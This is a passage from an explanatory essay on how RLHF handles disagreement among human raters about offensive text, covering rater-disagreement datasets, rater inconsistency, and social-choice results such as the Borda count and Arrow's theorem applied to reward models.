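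The same mistake could enter RLHF when raters compare replies. Suppose a user writes the castaway joke in African American English and asks a chatbot to improve the ending. One reply keeps the user's dialect, and the other rewrites everything in standard English. If raters find the dialect coarse, they will tend to choose the second reply, and the reward model will learn to score the dialect lower. A note about the dialect might prevent this, but somebody has to recognise the dialect first.

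### Judging a chatbot's replies

Social media comments are an imperfect guide to how people judge a chatbot, which has no ethnicity or religion and speaks for a company. Some people might object to a chatbot telling the castaway joke because, unlike a Jewish comedian, it cannot speak as an insider.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains judgements of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable reply. In the more closely controlled part of the study, 104 raters in the United States, recruited to represent different ages, genders and ethnic groups, each judged the same 350 conversations. In a second part, raters in the United States and India judged another 990 conversations.

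Raters answered questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy such as endorsing a product. A single "yes" made the reply unsafe, so the ratings cover safety in a broad sense, not just offensiveness. Raters in the first part judged replies safe about 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were unsure about the rest.

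The researchers also had the company's own safety experts label the conversations. The experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In 30% of all 350 conversations, the experts chose unsafe when most raters chose safe, while the opposite happened in only 4%. These experts also write rating guidelines, so the standard a company intends may be considerably stricter than the one its raters would apply on their own.

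Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, looked for differences between groups in both parts of the data. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A majority vote among the White raters alone would not have marked the reply as unsafe. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so its gap of 34 percentage points is not typical of the dataset.

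Across the whole dataset, Homan and colleagues found that race and gender had combined effects that neither could explain alone, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. A company that balanced its rater pool by race and gender separately could still miss some of these effects. Homan and colleagues also found Indigenous raters unusually sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, but there were only ten of them.

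Screening for careless raters may also have hidden some disagreement. The researchers excluded 31 people, and one warning sign they looked for was disagreeing unusually often with the other raters. They checked each flagged rater's answers before excluding anyone, which should have protected many sincere dissenters, but a rater from a small group with a distinctive view of offence would still be more likely to be flagged.

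### Preferences across 75 countries

People can dislike a reply even if it is safe. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied preferences more broadly by having 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, although the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. They rated up to four replies to their first message, each from a different model, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes a good reply.

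The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans. Some of these differences are probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 participants, the order of the top ten models was unstable, so a model could move several places by chance in a regional ranking based on few people. The topics people chose also affected the results.

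Preferences differed even when the topic was the same. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked the models whether God exists, and they did not all prefer the same kind of answer. The researchers also estimated what would happen if one group chose a model for everyone. In the American sample, a model chosen by 100 White participants tended to suit non-White participants less well than one chosen by a representative 100. The average for the whole population was slightly better under the White group's choice, so looking only at the average would hide the worse result for non-White participants.

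No model was the first choice of most people. Americans preferred the most popular model's reply over those of three others 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

PRISM provides little evidence about insults in particular, because participants rated replies as a whole and the dataset contains almost no toxic text. However, participants did give lower scores to refusals and to replies in which a model said that, as an AI, it had no opinions. A model that declined to tell any joke about religion might therefore disappoint many people, even if it offended very few.

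### Where groups agree

The disagreement in these studies is probably greater than in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for material that would divide people. When choosing half of their comments, Davani and colleagues favoured those that had split Jigsaw's original raters, which left out most comments that had seemed plainly toxic or plainly harmless. The DICES conversations came from people trying to provoke a chatbot, and PRISM participants were asked for controversial conversations. These samples therefore cannot show how often people in different countries disagree about clearly toxic or clearly harmless text.

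Groups often agreed, even on difficult material. Ingroup and outgroup raters agreed on 72.5% of the posts in ModelCitizens. The companion study to D3CODE found no significant difference in average ratings between North America and Western Europe, between sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian region, or between Oceania and the Sinosphere. Raters in two regions with similar averages could still have objected to different comments.

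The level of agreement a study finds also depends on how it measures agreement. Lai and colleagues report that raters were unanimous on only 0.5% of the comments in the D3CODE data, compared with 36% of posts in another dataset about violence. But unanimity in D3CODE required about 32 people to choose the same point on a five-point scale, while in the other dataset it required only about six people to agree. A single dissenter breaks unanimity, so the 0.5% figure does not show that nearly every comment was seriously controversial.

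PRISM participants also largely shared some priorities. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluent writing and helpfulness between 86 and 89 on average, with fairly little variation. They were much more divided about whether a model should reflect their own values, rating this 54 on average, with answers spread across most of the scale. For a request such as "explain how synagogues choose a rabbi", raters from many backgrounds would probably reward the same qualities in a reply. They would have fewer shared priorities to guide them if the user asked for the castaway joke.

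## How individuals differ from one another and from themselves

One person can answer the same question differently on different days, so some of the large variation between individuals in the 21-country study of offensiveness may not reflect lasting differences between people. A reward model learns from the recorded answers, which do not show why two of them conflict.

Suppose two raters judge the comment "Nice parking, grandma", posted under a video of a car stuck in a flower bed, and only one calls it toxic. One of them may have clicked the wrong button. Or the text may be ambiguous, with one rater assuming that a stranger is mocking an old woman and the other imagining a teenager teasing her friend. In that case, seeing the rest of the conversation might settle the disagreement. Or both may think that a stranger is mocking an old woman, but only one of them objects to jokes about age.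 More context will not remove that difference in values.

### Sorting disagreements by cause

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) tried to find out how often each kind of cause was responsible. Their dataset contains Reddit conversations in six languages. For nearly 3,000 comments, three fluent speakers each read the comment in its conversation and decided whether it might be toxic. Those who thought it implied something toxic then answered questions about the implication, such as whom it concerned and whether it was negative.

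The researchers then took 47 English comments on which all three annotators had agreed that there was a toxic implication, and had the annotators review their remaining disagreements. The annotators could put a disagreement down to a mistake, accept that the different answers were all correct, or attribute it to a difference in perspective, which usually meant that they had read the comment differently. They marked a few as unresolved. The results for four of the questions, as percentages of comments, were:

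| Question about the implication | Same answer | Mistake | All answers correct | Different perspective | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it concern? | 68 | 6 | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| Is it positive or negative? | 55 | 21 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Is it about a situation, a quality or behaviour? | 38 | 11 | 23 | 15 | 13 |
| When does it apply? | 34 | 4 | 38 | 19 | 4 |

A few disagreements had more than one cause and are counted under the one furthest to the right in the table. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

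Much of the disagreement disappeared on review. For example, one commenter wrote about the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and also complained that President Erdoğan had abandoned secularism. One annotator recorded that harm had come to Muslim Turks, and another that Erdoğan had behaved badly. The comment implies both, so the annotators had only described different parts of it.

The mix of causes also varied by question. Mistakes caused almost half of the disagreements about whether an implication was positive or negative, but few of those about when it applied. A company that wants its raters to agree more often would therefore need to know which question they disagree on before deciding whether to retrain them or rewrite the question.

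These shares come from a small sample, and the annotators were experts who sorted their own disagreements after seeing each other's answers, so they may have been generous in calling a colleague's answer valid. The sample includes only comments that everyone had already agreed were toxic, so it leaves out the disagreement that matters most for RLHF, which is over whether a comment is toxic at all. The English annotators' agreement on that question was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Schouten and colleagues did not sort those disagreements, so their data show a lot about mistakes and different readings but very little about values.

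Agreement is usually higher when a text leaves little room for interpretation. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, contrast explicit insults, which most people recognise, with texts that have several plausible readings. They used 9,649 texts, each marked as offensive or not by five raters. On average, 83% of the raters sided with the majority. This figure makes agreement look stronger than it is, because five raters choosing at random would average 69%. With only two options, at least three of the five always choose the same one.

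### What beliefs and group membership predict

If values cause some of the disagreement, raters' beliefs should help predict their answers. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found that more conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely than others to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A developer therefore could not correct for these raters' views by making all of their scores stricter, because that would make their ratings of African American English even harsher.

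Beliefs and backgrounds still explain only a small part of how a particular person will answer. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 requests to an AI system for harmfulness, from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children across borders). Most of the requests were borderline. Participants also reported their age, education, politics, religion and experience of abuse online, and the researchers measured traits such as empathy and moral outlook.

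People who had seen more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not, on their own, help predict the scores. All the demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed for combined effects between traits. Features of the requests, such as a risk to children, explained 27%.

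The 2.3% figure makes people's backgrounds look less important than they are. Much of the variation exists because some requests are far more harmful than others, which no fact about a rater could explain, as Li and colleagues themselves point out. A fairer comparison would consider only the differences between people. The 21-country study allows a rough version of this for geography. Country and region accounted for about a twelfth of the variation between people, which is still a small share.

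Group membership can predict a group's average rating fairly well, but it can be a poor guide to an individual's. Even in the conversation about "the lynching tree", which showed an unusually large gap, someone who guessed "unsafe" for every Black rater and "safe" for every White rater would be wrong about a third of the time. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual people improved predictions of their scores but left considerable room for improvement. This approach also assumes each person has a fairly stable standard for the model to learn.

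### The same person asked twice

Survey researchers have doubted this assumption for decades. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same policy question months apart, many people's first and second answers were almost unrelated. He concluded that many respondents had no real opinion and answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, so the wording of the question affects their answer. For instance, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate.

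In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (also circulated as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same thing happens in preference data. They searched PRISM, the 75-country preference dataset, for cases where a participant had scored the same reply to the same message more than once. In 44 cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and the average difference was 35.

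The researchers judged that in 25 of these cases the participant had no real preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the participant seemed to have weighed the reply differently each time. One gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion or carelessness. In the remaining case, the participant seemed to have a real but unsettled view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political opinion.

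These cases do not show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Some may also reflect stable preferences. PRISM participants saw up to four opening replies together, so the same participant might have scored a plain greeting 100 beside three worse replies and 10 beside three friendlier ones.

The paper's broader estimates are hard to interpret. It reports large differences in 19.9% of PRISM's pairs of similar prompts in one place and 54.9% in another, where the pool of pairs is much larger. Because the researchers measured the similarity of the prompts, the larger pool may include different replies to the same prompt, which raters are supposed to score differently.

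Their test of wording is clearer. In the PluriHarms data, they found three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent. When one person had scored both requests in a pair, the scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to one request for how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits and 0 to the other version. Large differences were much rarer for a pair about Goldman Sachs executives (5%) than for the pairs about reactors (24%) and software security (22%). Raters who know little about reactors may have had to guess how dangerous each request was.

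Some of these raters may also have noticed a difference that the researchers considered unimportant. The first reactor request mentioned "ignoring alarms", while the second mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown, and raters scored the first 15 points higher on average. A reaction to a phrase that many people share is not random inconsistency, even if an engineer would think it was wrong.

People may also fail to recognise their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked people to compare texts and then secretly swapped some of their recorded preferences. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that asking raters to review their answers would catch few errors. It is weaker evidence that the original choices were arbitrary, since a person can have good reasons for preferring an unfamiliar text and soon forget which one they chose.

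### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. This result comes only from PluriHarms. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". They compared the verdicts of all the raters with those of the more consistent half and those of the less consistent half.

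The counts in the paper's appendix do not quite match the headline figure. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, so the headline figure may combine them. If so, 11.3% is the better estimate of the effect of removing the less consistent raters. Removing half of the raters at random would probably have changed some verdicts too, because the dataset contains many borderline requests.

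The definition of inconsistency is a more serious problem. PluriHarms participants did not score the same request twice, so the researchers measured how much each person's scores varied across different requests on one theme, such as self-harm. They divided this by the variation expected among the same number of that person's scores picked at random. A ratio well below 1 counted as consistent, and a ratio near 1 suggested a weak preference or none.

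Suppose one rater gives five requests about self-harm scores between 90 and 100, although her scores on other themes vary widely. Another gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how dangerous each request is, and judges every other theme the same way. The first rater's ratio will be low and the second's will be close to 1. The second rater would seem to have no real standard, even though she may be the more careful one.

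This could also help explain the paper's finding that raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. Someone who gives nearly every request on a serious theme a score close to 100 will have both high scores and little variation on that theme. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters make the overall standard more permissive, but removing raters with high ratios could remove people who distinguish between mild and serious requests, and leave a stricter standard that is no more reliable. The researchers say it is still unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted a person's ratio, so a company could not avoid inconsistent raters by hiring from particular groups.

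### Tired and distressed raters

Working conditions might also change a rater's answers. Some people who compare chatbot replies may also moderate violent or abusive material for the same contractor. After several hours of reading threats, a rater might hardly notice a mild insult, or might find it harder to bear.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain why this could matter even in a large dataset. In the earlier example of the civil and insulting drafts, rested raters might choose the civil one 88% of the time and distressed raters only 70% of the time. If half of the comparisons come from distressed raters, the civil draft will be chosen 79% of the time overall. The gap between the drafts' scores will then be about 1.3 instead of 2.0, so training will penalise the insult less. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions would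 only measure the 79% more precisely.

Nobody knows whether the effect exists in preference data, or whether it is close to this large. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for an audit, but no results from raters. They note that most public evidence about psychological strain comes from content moderation, and that there is much less about people who compare replies. Testing the hypothesis properly would require records that companies rarely release, such as how long each rater had been working and what they had read before each comparison.

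### When an inconsistent answer still reflects a preference

People can be inconsistent and still have real preferences. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this because it predicts only the probability of a choice. Suppose a rater would choose the civil draft over the insulting one 80% of the time. If she judged the pair twice, she would contradict herself 32% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater with no preference. One contradiction is therefore weak evidence that a rater does not care, and developers who discarded every contradictory answer would lose much information.

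Ghafouri and colleagues accept that better models of noise might help, but object that many of these errors are not random. Random errors shrink the civil draft's lead but don't reverse it. If an alarming phrase or a confusing scale pushes many raters in the same direction, averaging their answers will preserve the error.

Developers can repeat questions to help distinguish a noisy preference from no preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. On 20 repeated comparisons, the rater with an 80% preference would match her earlier answer about 14 times on average, and someone choosing at random would match it 10 times. Either number could easily vary by two through chance, so even this test would misjudge some people.

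A person who really objects to jokes about age should usually object to "Nice parking, grandma" whether it appears first or second on the screen. She should also tend to object to similar jokes, and perhaps hide such comments when she sees them online. If her answers depend mainly on the order of the options and are unrelated to anything else she says or does, they probably contain little information about her values.

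Even a perfectly consistent rater may misread the question. One rater might take "Is this offensive?" to mean "Does this offend me?", while another takes it to mean "Would this offend the driver?" Each could give the same answer every time, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference, but asking the raters how they understood it might.

### What better questions and conditions can change

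To reduce mistakes and ambiguity, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers give raters concrete examples, ask about separate qualities instead of overall quality, allow "unsure" as an answer and set realistic deadlines. They also advise against asking for fine-grained scores on greetings, since it is enough to know whether a greeting is acceptable. They have not tested whether these changes produce a better model. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items to check for inconsistency would add $250 to a $5,000 rating budget.

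Some of these changes also involve a choice about whose preferences count. Suppose a company shows raters the whole conversation around "Nice parking, grandma", and it reveals that a stranger is mocking an elderly driver. Raters who had imagined two friends may change their answers, but some will still think the joke is harmless and others will still think it is cruel. If both sides would give the same answers next week, when well rested, the company cannot treat their disagreement as an error in its data.

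## What one reward model does with divided raters

Some raters will still disagree when they are well rested and the question is clearer, but developers usually train one reward model on all their answers. That model gives each reply a single score, so it turns the disagreement into a rule about which reply to favour, and this can happen without anyone choosing the rule or noticing it.

### From a division of opinion to a rule

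Suppose a user wants a joke for a friend's sixtieth birthday card. A language model writes a mild joke about the number of candles and a sharper one about an undertaker measuring the friend. Group A makes up 60% of the raters, and its members prefer the mild joke 90% of the time. Group B makes up the other 40%, and its members prefer the mild joke 20% of the time.

The training data do not record the groups. They show only that raters chose the milder joke in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry model converts into a score gap of 0.49. If both jokes start out equally likely, the ideal policy then depends on β, the price of departing from the reference model. The second row of the table shows what happens if the two groups swap shares:

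| Rater pool | Pooled preference for the milder joke | Score gap | Milder joke told at β = 1 | Milder joke told at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% A, 40% B | 62% | 0.49 | 62% | 99% |
| 40% A, 60% B | 48% | −0.08 | 48% | 31% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the division of opinion. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the reward gap by ten before converting it back into a probability, so the policy almost always gives the response preferred by the 62% majority. Members of group B, who would usually choose the sharper joke, hardly ever get it.

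Nobody's opinion of either joke differs between the two rows, but at β = 0.1 the milder joke goes from appearing nearly always to less than a third of the time. A company could cause a change like this by accident, for example by moving its rating work to a different vendor.

Real training stops short of the ideal policy. At Anthropic, the policies Bai and colleagues trained moved much less than the formula implies, so the 99% and 31% indicate the direction of change rather than forecast its size. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) also treats the formula as an idealisation, but warns that strong optimisation can magnify small gaps between scores. It cites studies in which training amplified majority views and made replies less diverse.

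Developers can also widen the score gap before training by keeping only the majority verdict when several raters judge the same pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects do this and discard the other judgements as noise. If each label came from a majority vote of five raters drawn at random from the first pool, the milder joke would win 72% of the time, and the gap would grow from 0.49 to 0.93. Parappan and Henao (2026) object in *Labels have Human Values* that majority labels suppress real differences in values.

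The gap of 0.49 doesn't show why raters were divided. It would be the same if every rater chose the milder joke 62% of the time. Averaging would do little harm in that case, because nobody would have a strong preference, but with groups A and B it overrides the settled preference of two raters in five.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as membership of group A or B, the day of the week, or whether the developer had asked the rater to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. They proved that reward learning combines judgements across hidden contexts in the same way as a voting rule called the Borda count, which here scores each reply by the average probability that a rater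 will prefer it to another reply picked at random.

In the proof, training raises a reply's score if the reply wins more comparisons than the scores predict, and lowers it if the reply wins fewer. The scores stop changing when every reply's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the reply that wins more often on average must end up with the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

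The Borda count agrees with the majority when there are only two jokes, but it can differ from the majority when there are three. Suppose the language model also writes a weak pun, and a different pool of raters judges all three jokes. In this pool, 60% of raters put the sharper joke first, the milder one second and the pun last. The other 40% put the milder joke first, the pun second and the sharper joke last.

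The sharper joke beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The milder joke beats the sharper one only 40% of the time but always beats the pun, so its average is 70%. The milder joke therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the sharper joke to either alternative. The fitted scores imply that 58% of raters prefer the milder joke to the sharper one, but only 40% do. If the jokes start out equally likely, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 tells the milder joke about 21 times as often as the sharper one.

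The Borda count tends to favour replies that few people strongly object to. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that this gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones. A developer who wants to avoid insults might welcome this, because the 40% who ranked the sharper joke last may be the people it hurts. The advantage for bland replies is less welcome when the polarising reply is a frank answer to a question about religion.

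The result also depends on which replies the language model wrote. Without the pun, the sharper joke would win by 60% to 40%. With ten more puns like it, the milder joke's average would rise to 95%, while the sharper joke's would stay at 60%. Language models often write many versions of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions reflects how developers sampled and filtered the replies as much as it reflects anyone's preferences.

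The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two replies, and a reward model free to give each reply any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that learned scores closely matched the Borda count in a small artificial experiment. For a large model, the theorem is better read as describing a tendency than an exact result.

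### Strength of feeling

A comparison records which reply a rater prefers but not how much the choice matters to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users feel this way, the reward model learns to penalise information about the grant.

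Suppose reading about the grant annoys a well-off student by one point and helps a poorer student by 20. Students then gain 3.2 points on average, but four in five comparisons still favor the answer that leaves the grant out. The sharper birthday joke could win most comparisons yet do harm on average, if it slightly amused most readers and badly hurt a few.

This problem disappears if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, because the Borda count then ranks replies in the same order as their average benefit. That assumption is plausible for misclicks but much less so for slurs, since people's reactions to a slur vary far more than their reactions to "Happy birthday". Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could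 be dangerous, and they do not conclude that strong feelings should always count for more.

Halpern and colleagues describe how much total benefit can be lost by choosing the Borda winner. Each rater's benefit from a reply is measured from 0 to 1, and η measures how reliably raters choose the reply that benefits them more. When η is large, the best reply can produce about η times as much total benefit as the Borda winner in the worst case, and possibly more. No method that gets one anonymous comparison from each rater can guarantee a ratio much below η/2.

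The loss grows with η because decisive raters reveal less about how strongly they feel. At η = 10, a rater who would gain half a point from one reply chooses it 99.3% of the time, and a rater who would gain a full point chooses it more than 99.9% of the time. Their answers look almost the same, although one would gain twice as much. These losses are worst cases, so they do not show how much benefit a typical chatbot loses.

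Raters who understood the Borda count could also gain by misreporting. In the three-joke example, suppose the 60% who like the sharper joke pretend to prefer the pun to the milder joke. The milder joke's average falls from 70% to 40%, the pun's rises to 50%, and the sharper joke wins with 60%. Paid raters have little reason to do this, and they see only a few of the replies. The risk seems greater when a company learns from its users' votes, because users could organise to make a chatbot ruder or more prudish.

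### What no pooling rule can do

A developer might hope to find a better rule than the Borda count. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings must have some serious defect. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies his theorem to RLHF. It concerns four demands:

- If everyone prefers one reply to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two replies depends only on how people rank those two.
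- The collective ranking is consistent, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

When there are three or more replies and people can rank them in any order, no rule can meet all four demands. Under the idealised conditions of the Borda theorem, reward learning meets all but the second, which is why adding a pun could reverse the order of the other two jokes.

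Deciding each pair by majority vote would satisfy the second demand but can violate the third. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three jokes, from best to worst, as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two thirds of raters prefer X to Y, two thirds Y to Z, and two thirds Z to X. Single scores cannot represent this cycle. A reward model would give all three jokes the same score, although each loses to one of the others by two to one.

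*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such circles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, if preferences can take any form. Preferences about abuse are probably more orderly. For example, a threat that nearly everyone ranks below two civil replies cannot be part of a circle with them. The paper also cites a more reassuring result, that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single person judges each comparison. That presumably means the majority of the recorded judgements, which is just one person's opinion when only one person has judged a pair.

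Mishra also applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which shows that no rule can always give two people the final say over their own private choices and also respect every unanimous preference. In Sen's example, a prude and a libertine share a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would like somebody to read it, preferably the prude. If each decides for himself, the libertine reads the book and the prude does not, even though both would have preferred that only the prude read it.

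Mishra concludes from this that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. But the theorem shows only that some combinations of preferences make every rule fail. It does not show that real users have those preferences, and it relies on people caring about each other's private choices. Mishra's recommendation that developers publish how they combine raters' judgements makes sense even without this conclusion.

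Elections are also an imperfect model for RLHF, as Dai and Fleisig (2024) discuss in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. Voters rank a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas raters compare a tiny fraction of possible replies, and the reward model has to extend their judgements to new replies, new prompts and people who never rated anything. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the large literature that followed Arrow's theorem, which looks for good rules under weaker conditions than his.

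The need to generalise causes a failure that ordinary voting rules avoid. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a reward model can rank two replies in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better. Their proof covers models that score a reply by adding up weighted features. The weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, so patterns in the other comparisons can override a unanimous judgement about one pair.

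Every rater might prefer a summary of the trial that quotes the defendant calling a referee "a fat idiot" to one that leaves the phrase out. But if replies containing insults lost nearly all the other comparisons, a simple reward model would learn a large penalty for insults and score the preferred summary lower. A large network can learn to treat quoted insults differently if the data contain enough examples. However, Halpern and colleagues report that later researchers extended the result to richer kinds of reward model, so a bigger network does not guarantee a solution.

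### Whose views reward models express

These theorems describe what training could do with divided raters. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested whose opinions seven existing open reward models favour. Elle paired each of 493 questions from American opinion surveys with every possible answer and recorded the models' scores. Elle then converted each model's scores into percentages, as if they were the shares of a population choosing each answer, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. A second test used data from PRISM, the 75-country preference study.

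Results differed more between models than between groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 for one model to 0.93 for another. But ranking the groups by agreement tended to give a similar order for each model. In the American data, the correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.67, and was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and close to zero for citizenship. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well.

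This pattern would be surprising if reward models simply copied their raters, since most raters in OpenAI's survey were graduates and few were American. The method may explain part of it, because a reward model that gave all the answers similar scores would seem closest to groups whose members were evenly divided, whatever it had learned. The questions also covered subjects such as science and politics rather than insults, and Elle gathered most of the data in 2024.

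A test of stereotypes comes closer to offensiveness. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the reward model scores possible answers about who planted the bomb. On such questions, two of the seven models tended to favour the stereotyped answer, and two others tended to favour "unknown". A developer who picked one of these models from a leaderboard would also adopt its way of scoring stereotypes.

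Elle also tried to shift the models' opinions by adding a description of a person or telling the model to answer as a member of a particular group. These prompts had only small effects and often worsened the match with that group. At least for these models, telling the reward model who is asking would not have been a reliable way to adapt its standard.

A reward model may get some of its preferences from the language model it is built from, as well as from human raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, some built from Meta's Llama and others from Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every word or word-piece in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

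One developer built reward models from both Llama and Gemma with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". In 27 positively worded versions of the question, reward models built from Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built from Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. In 27 versions that asked for something bad, such as the worst thing ever, both differences reversed. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models before any reward training.

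They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed only during the first third of training. Across runs of different sizes, largely removing the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still showed a difference after 100,000. Anthropic's early dataset had 44,000 comparisons about harmlessness, so such a difference could plausibly survive training on a dataset of realistic size.

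How much this matters for offensive text is uncertain. Gemma-based models also ranked words about care more favourably, and in the 21-country study, people who cared more about protecting others tended to find comments more offensive. A reward model built from Gemma might therefore score an insult lower than one built from Llama would, but Christian and colleagues did not test this. They mostly studied one-word answers, and say that RLHF is effective at changing tone and reducing harmful content, so raters' comparisons may affect how a reward model scores insults more than how it ranks words like "love" and "freedom".

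The language model's starting point also affects the result of the final stage of training. If the reference model tells the milder birthday joke only 20% of the time, then with the first pool of raters and β = 1, the ideal policy tells it 29% of the time, even though 62% of comparisons favoured it. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy tells it 97% of the time. Heavier training (a lower β) makes the policy depend less on the internet text that the model learned from and more on the preferences of the largest group of raters.

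### Why the result is only a general guideline

These findings support the argument that RLHF can teach a model only a general guideline about offensiveness, which will suit some people and situations badly. This is because a reward model gives each reply one score, while raters disagree about many replies and come from a narrow pool.

Each reply gets one score, but the score depends on the conversation. If the user mentions that his friend loves black humour, a good reward model can score the sharper joke higher. The guideline can therefore be quite detailed, but it cannot take into account anything the conversation leaves out, which usually includes who will read the reply and how they will feel about it.

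In the first pool of raters, always telling the milder joke gives people the joke they would have chosen 62% of the time. The ideal policy at β = 1 tells it 62% of the time. This preserves variety but succeeds only 53% of the time, because the policy has no information about who would like which joke. If it were given each reader's group and told that group's usual favourite, it would succeed 86% of the time.

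The claim that raters are divided about many replies is harder to assess. Most of the studies of disagreement deliberately used divisive material, and some of the disagreement came from mistakes or unclear questions. Raters may disagree about only a small share of what a chatbot writes. If so, a general guideline is adequate for most conversations, and the argument applies mainly to humour, religion, politics, dialect and other subjects on which people have lasting differences.

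Good evidence shows that early models relied on narrow rater pools. For instance, about 20 people produced 80% of Anthropic's data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit rule for combining their views, not the preferences of society. Much less is known about the rater pools for current models.

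Even a perfectly representative pool would produce the same 62% and the same score gap if groups A and B made up 60% and 40% of humanity. Broader recruitment can make the guideline fairer by changing whose preferences it reflects, but the outvoted group would still get the joke it considers worse.

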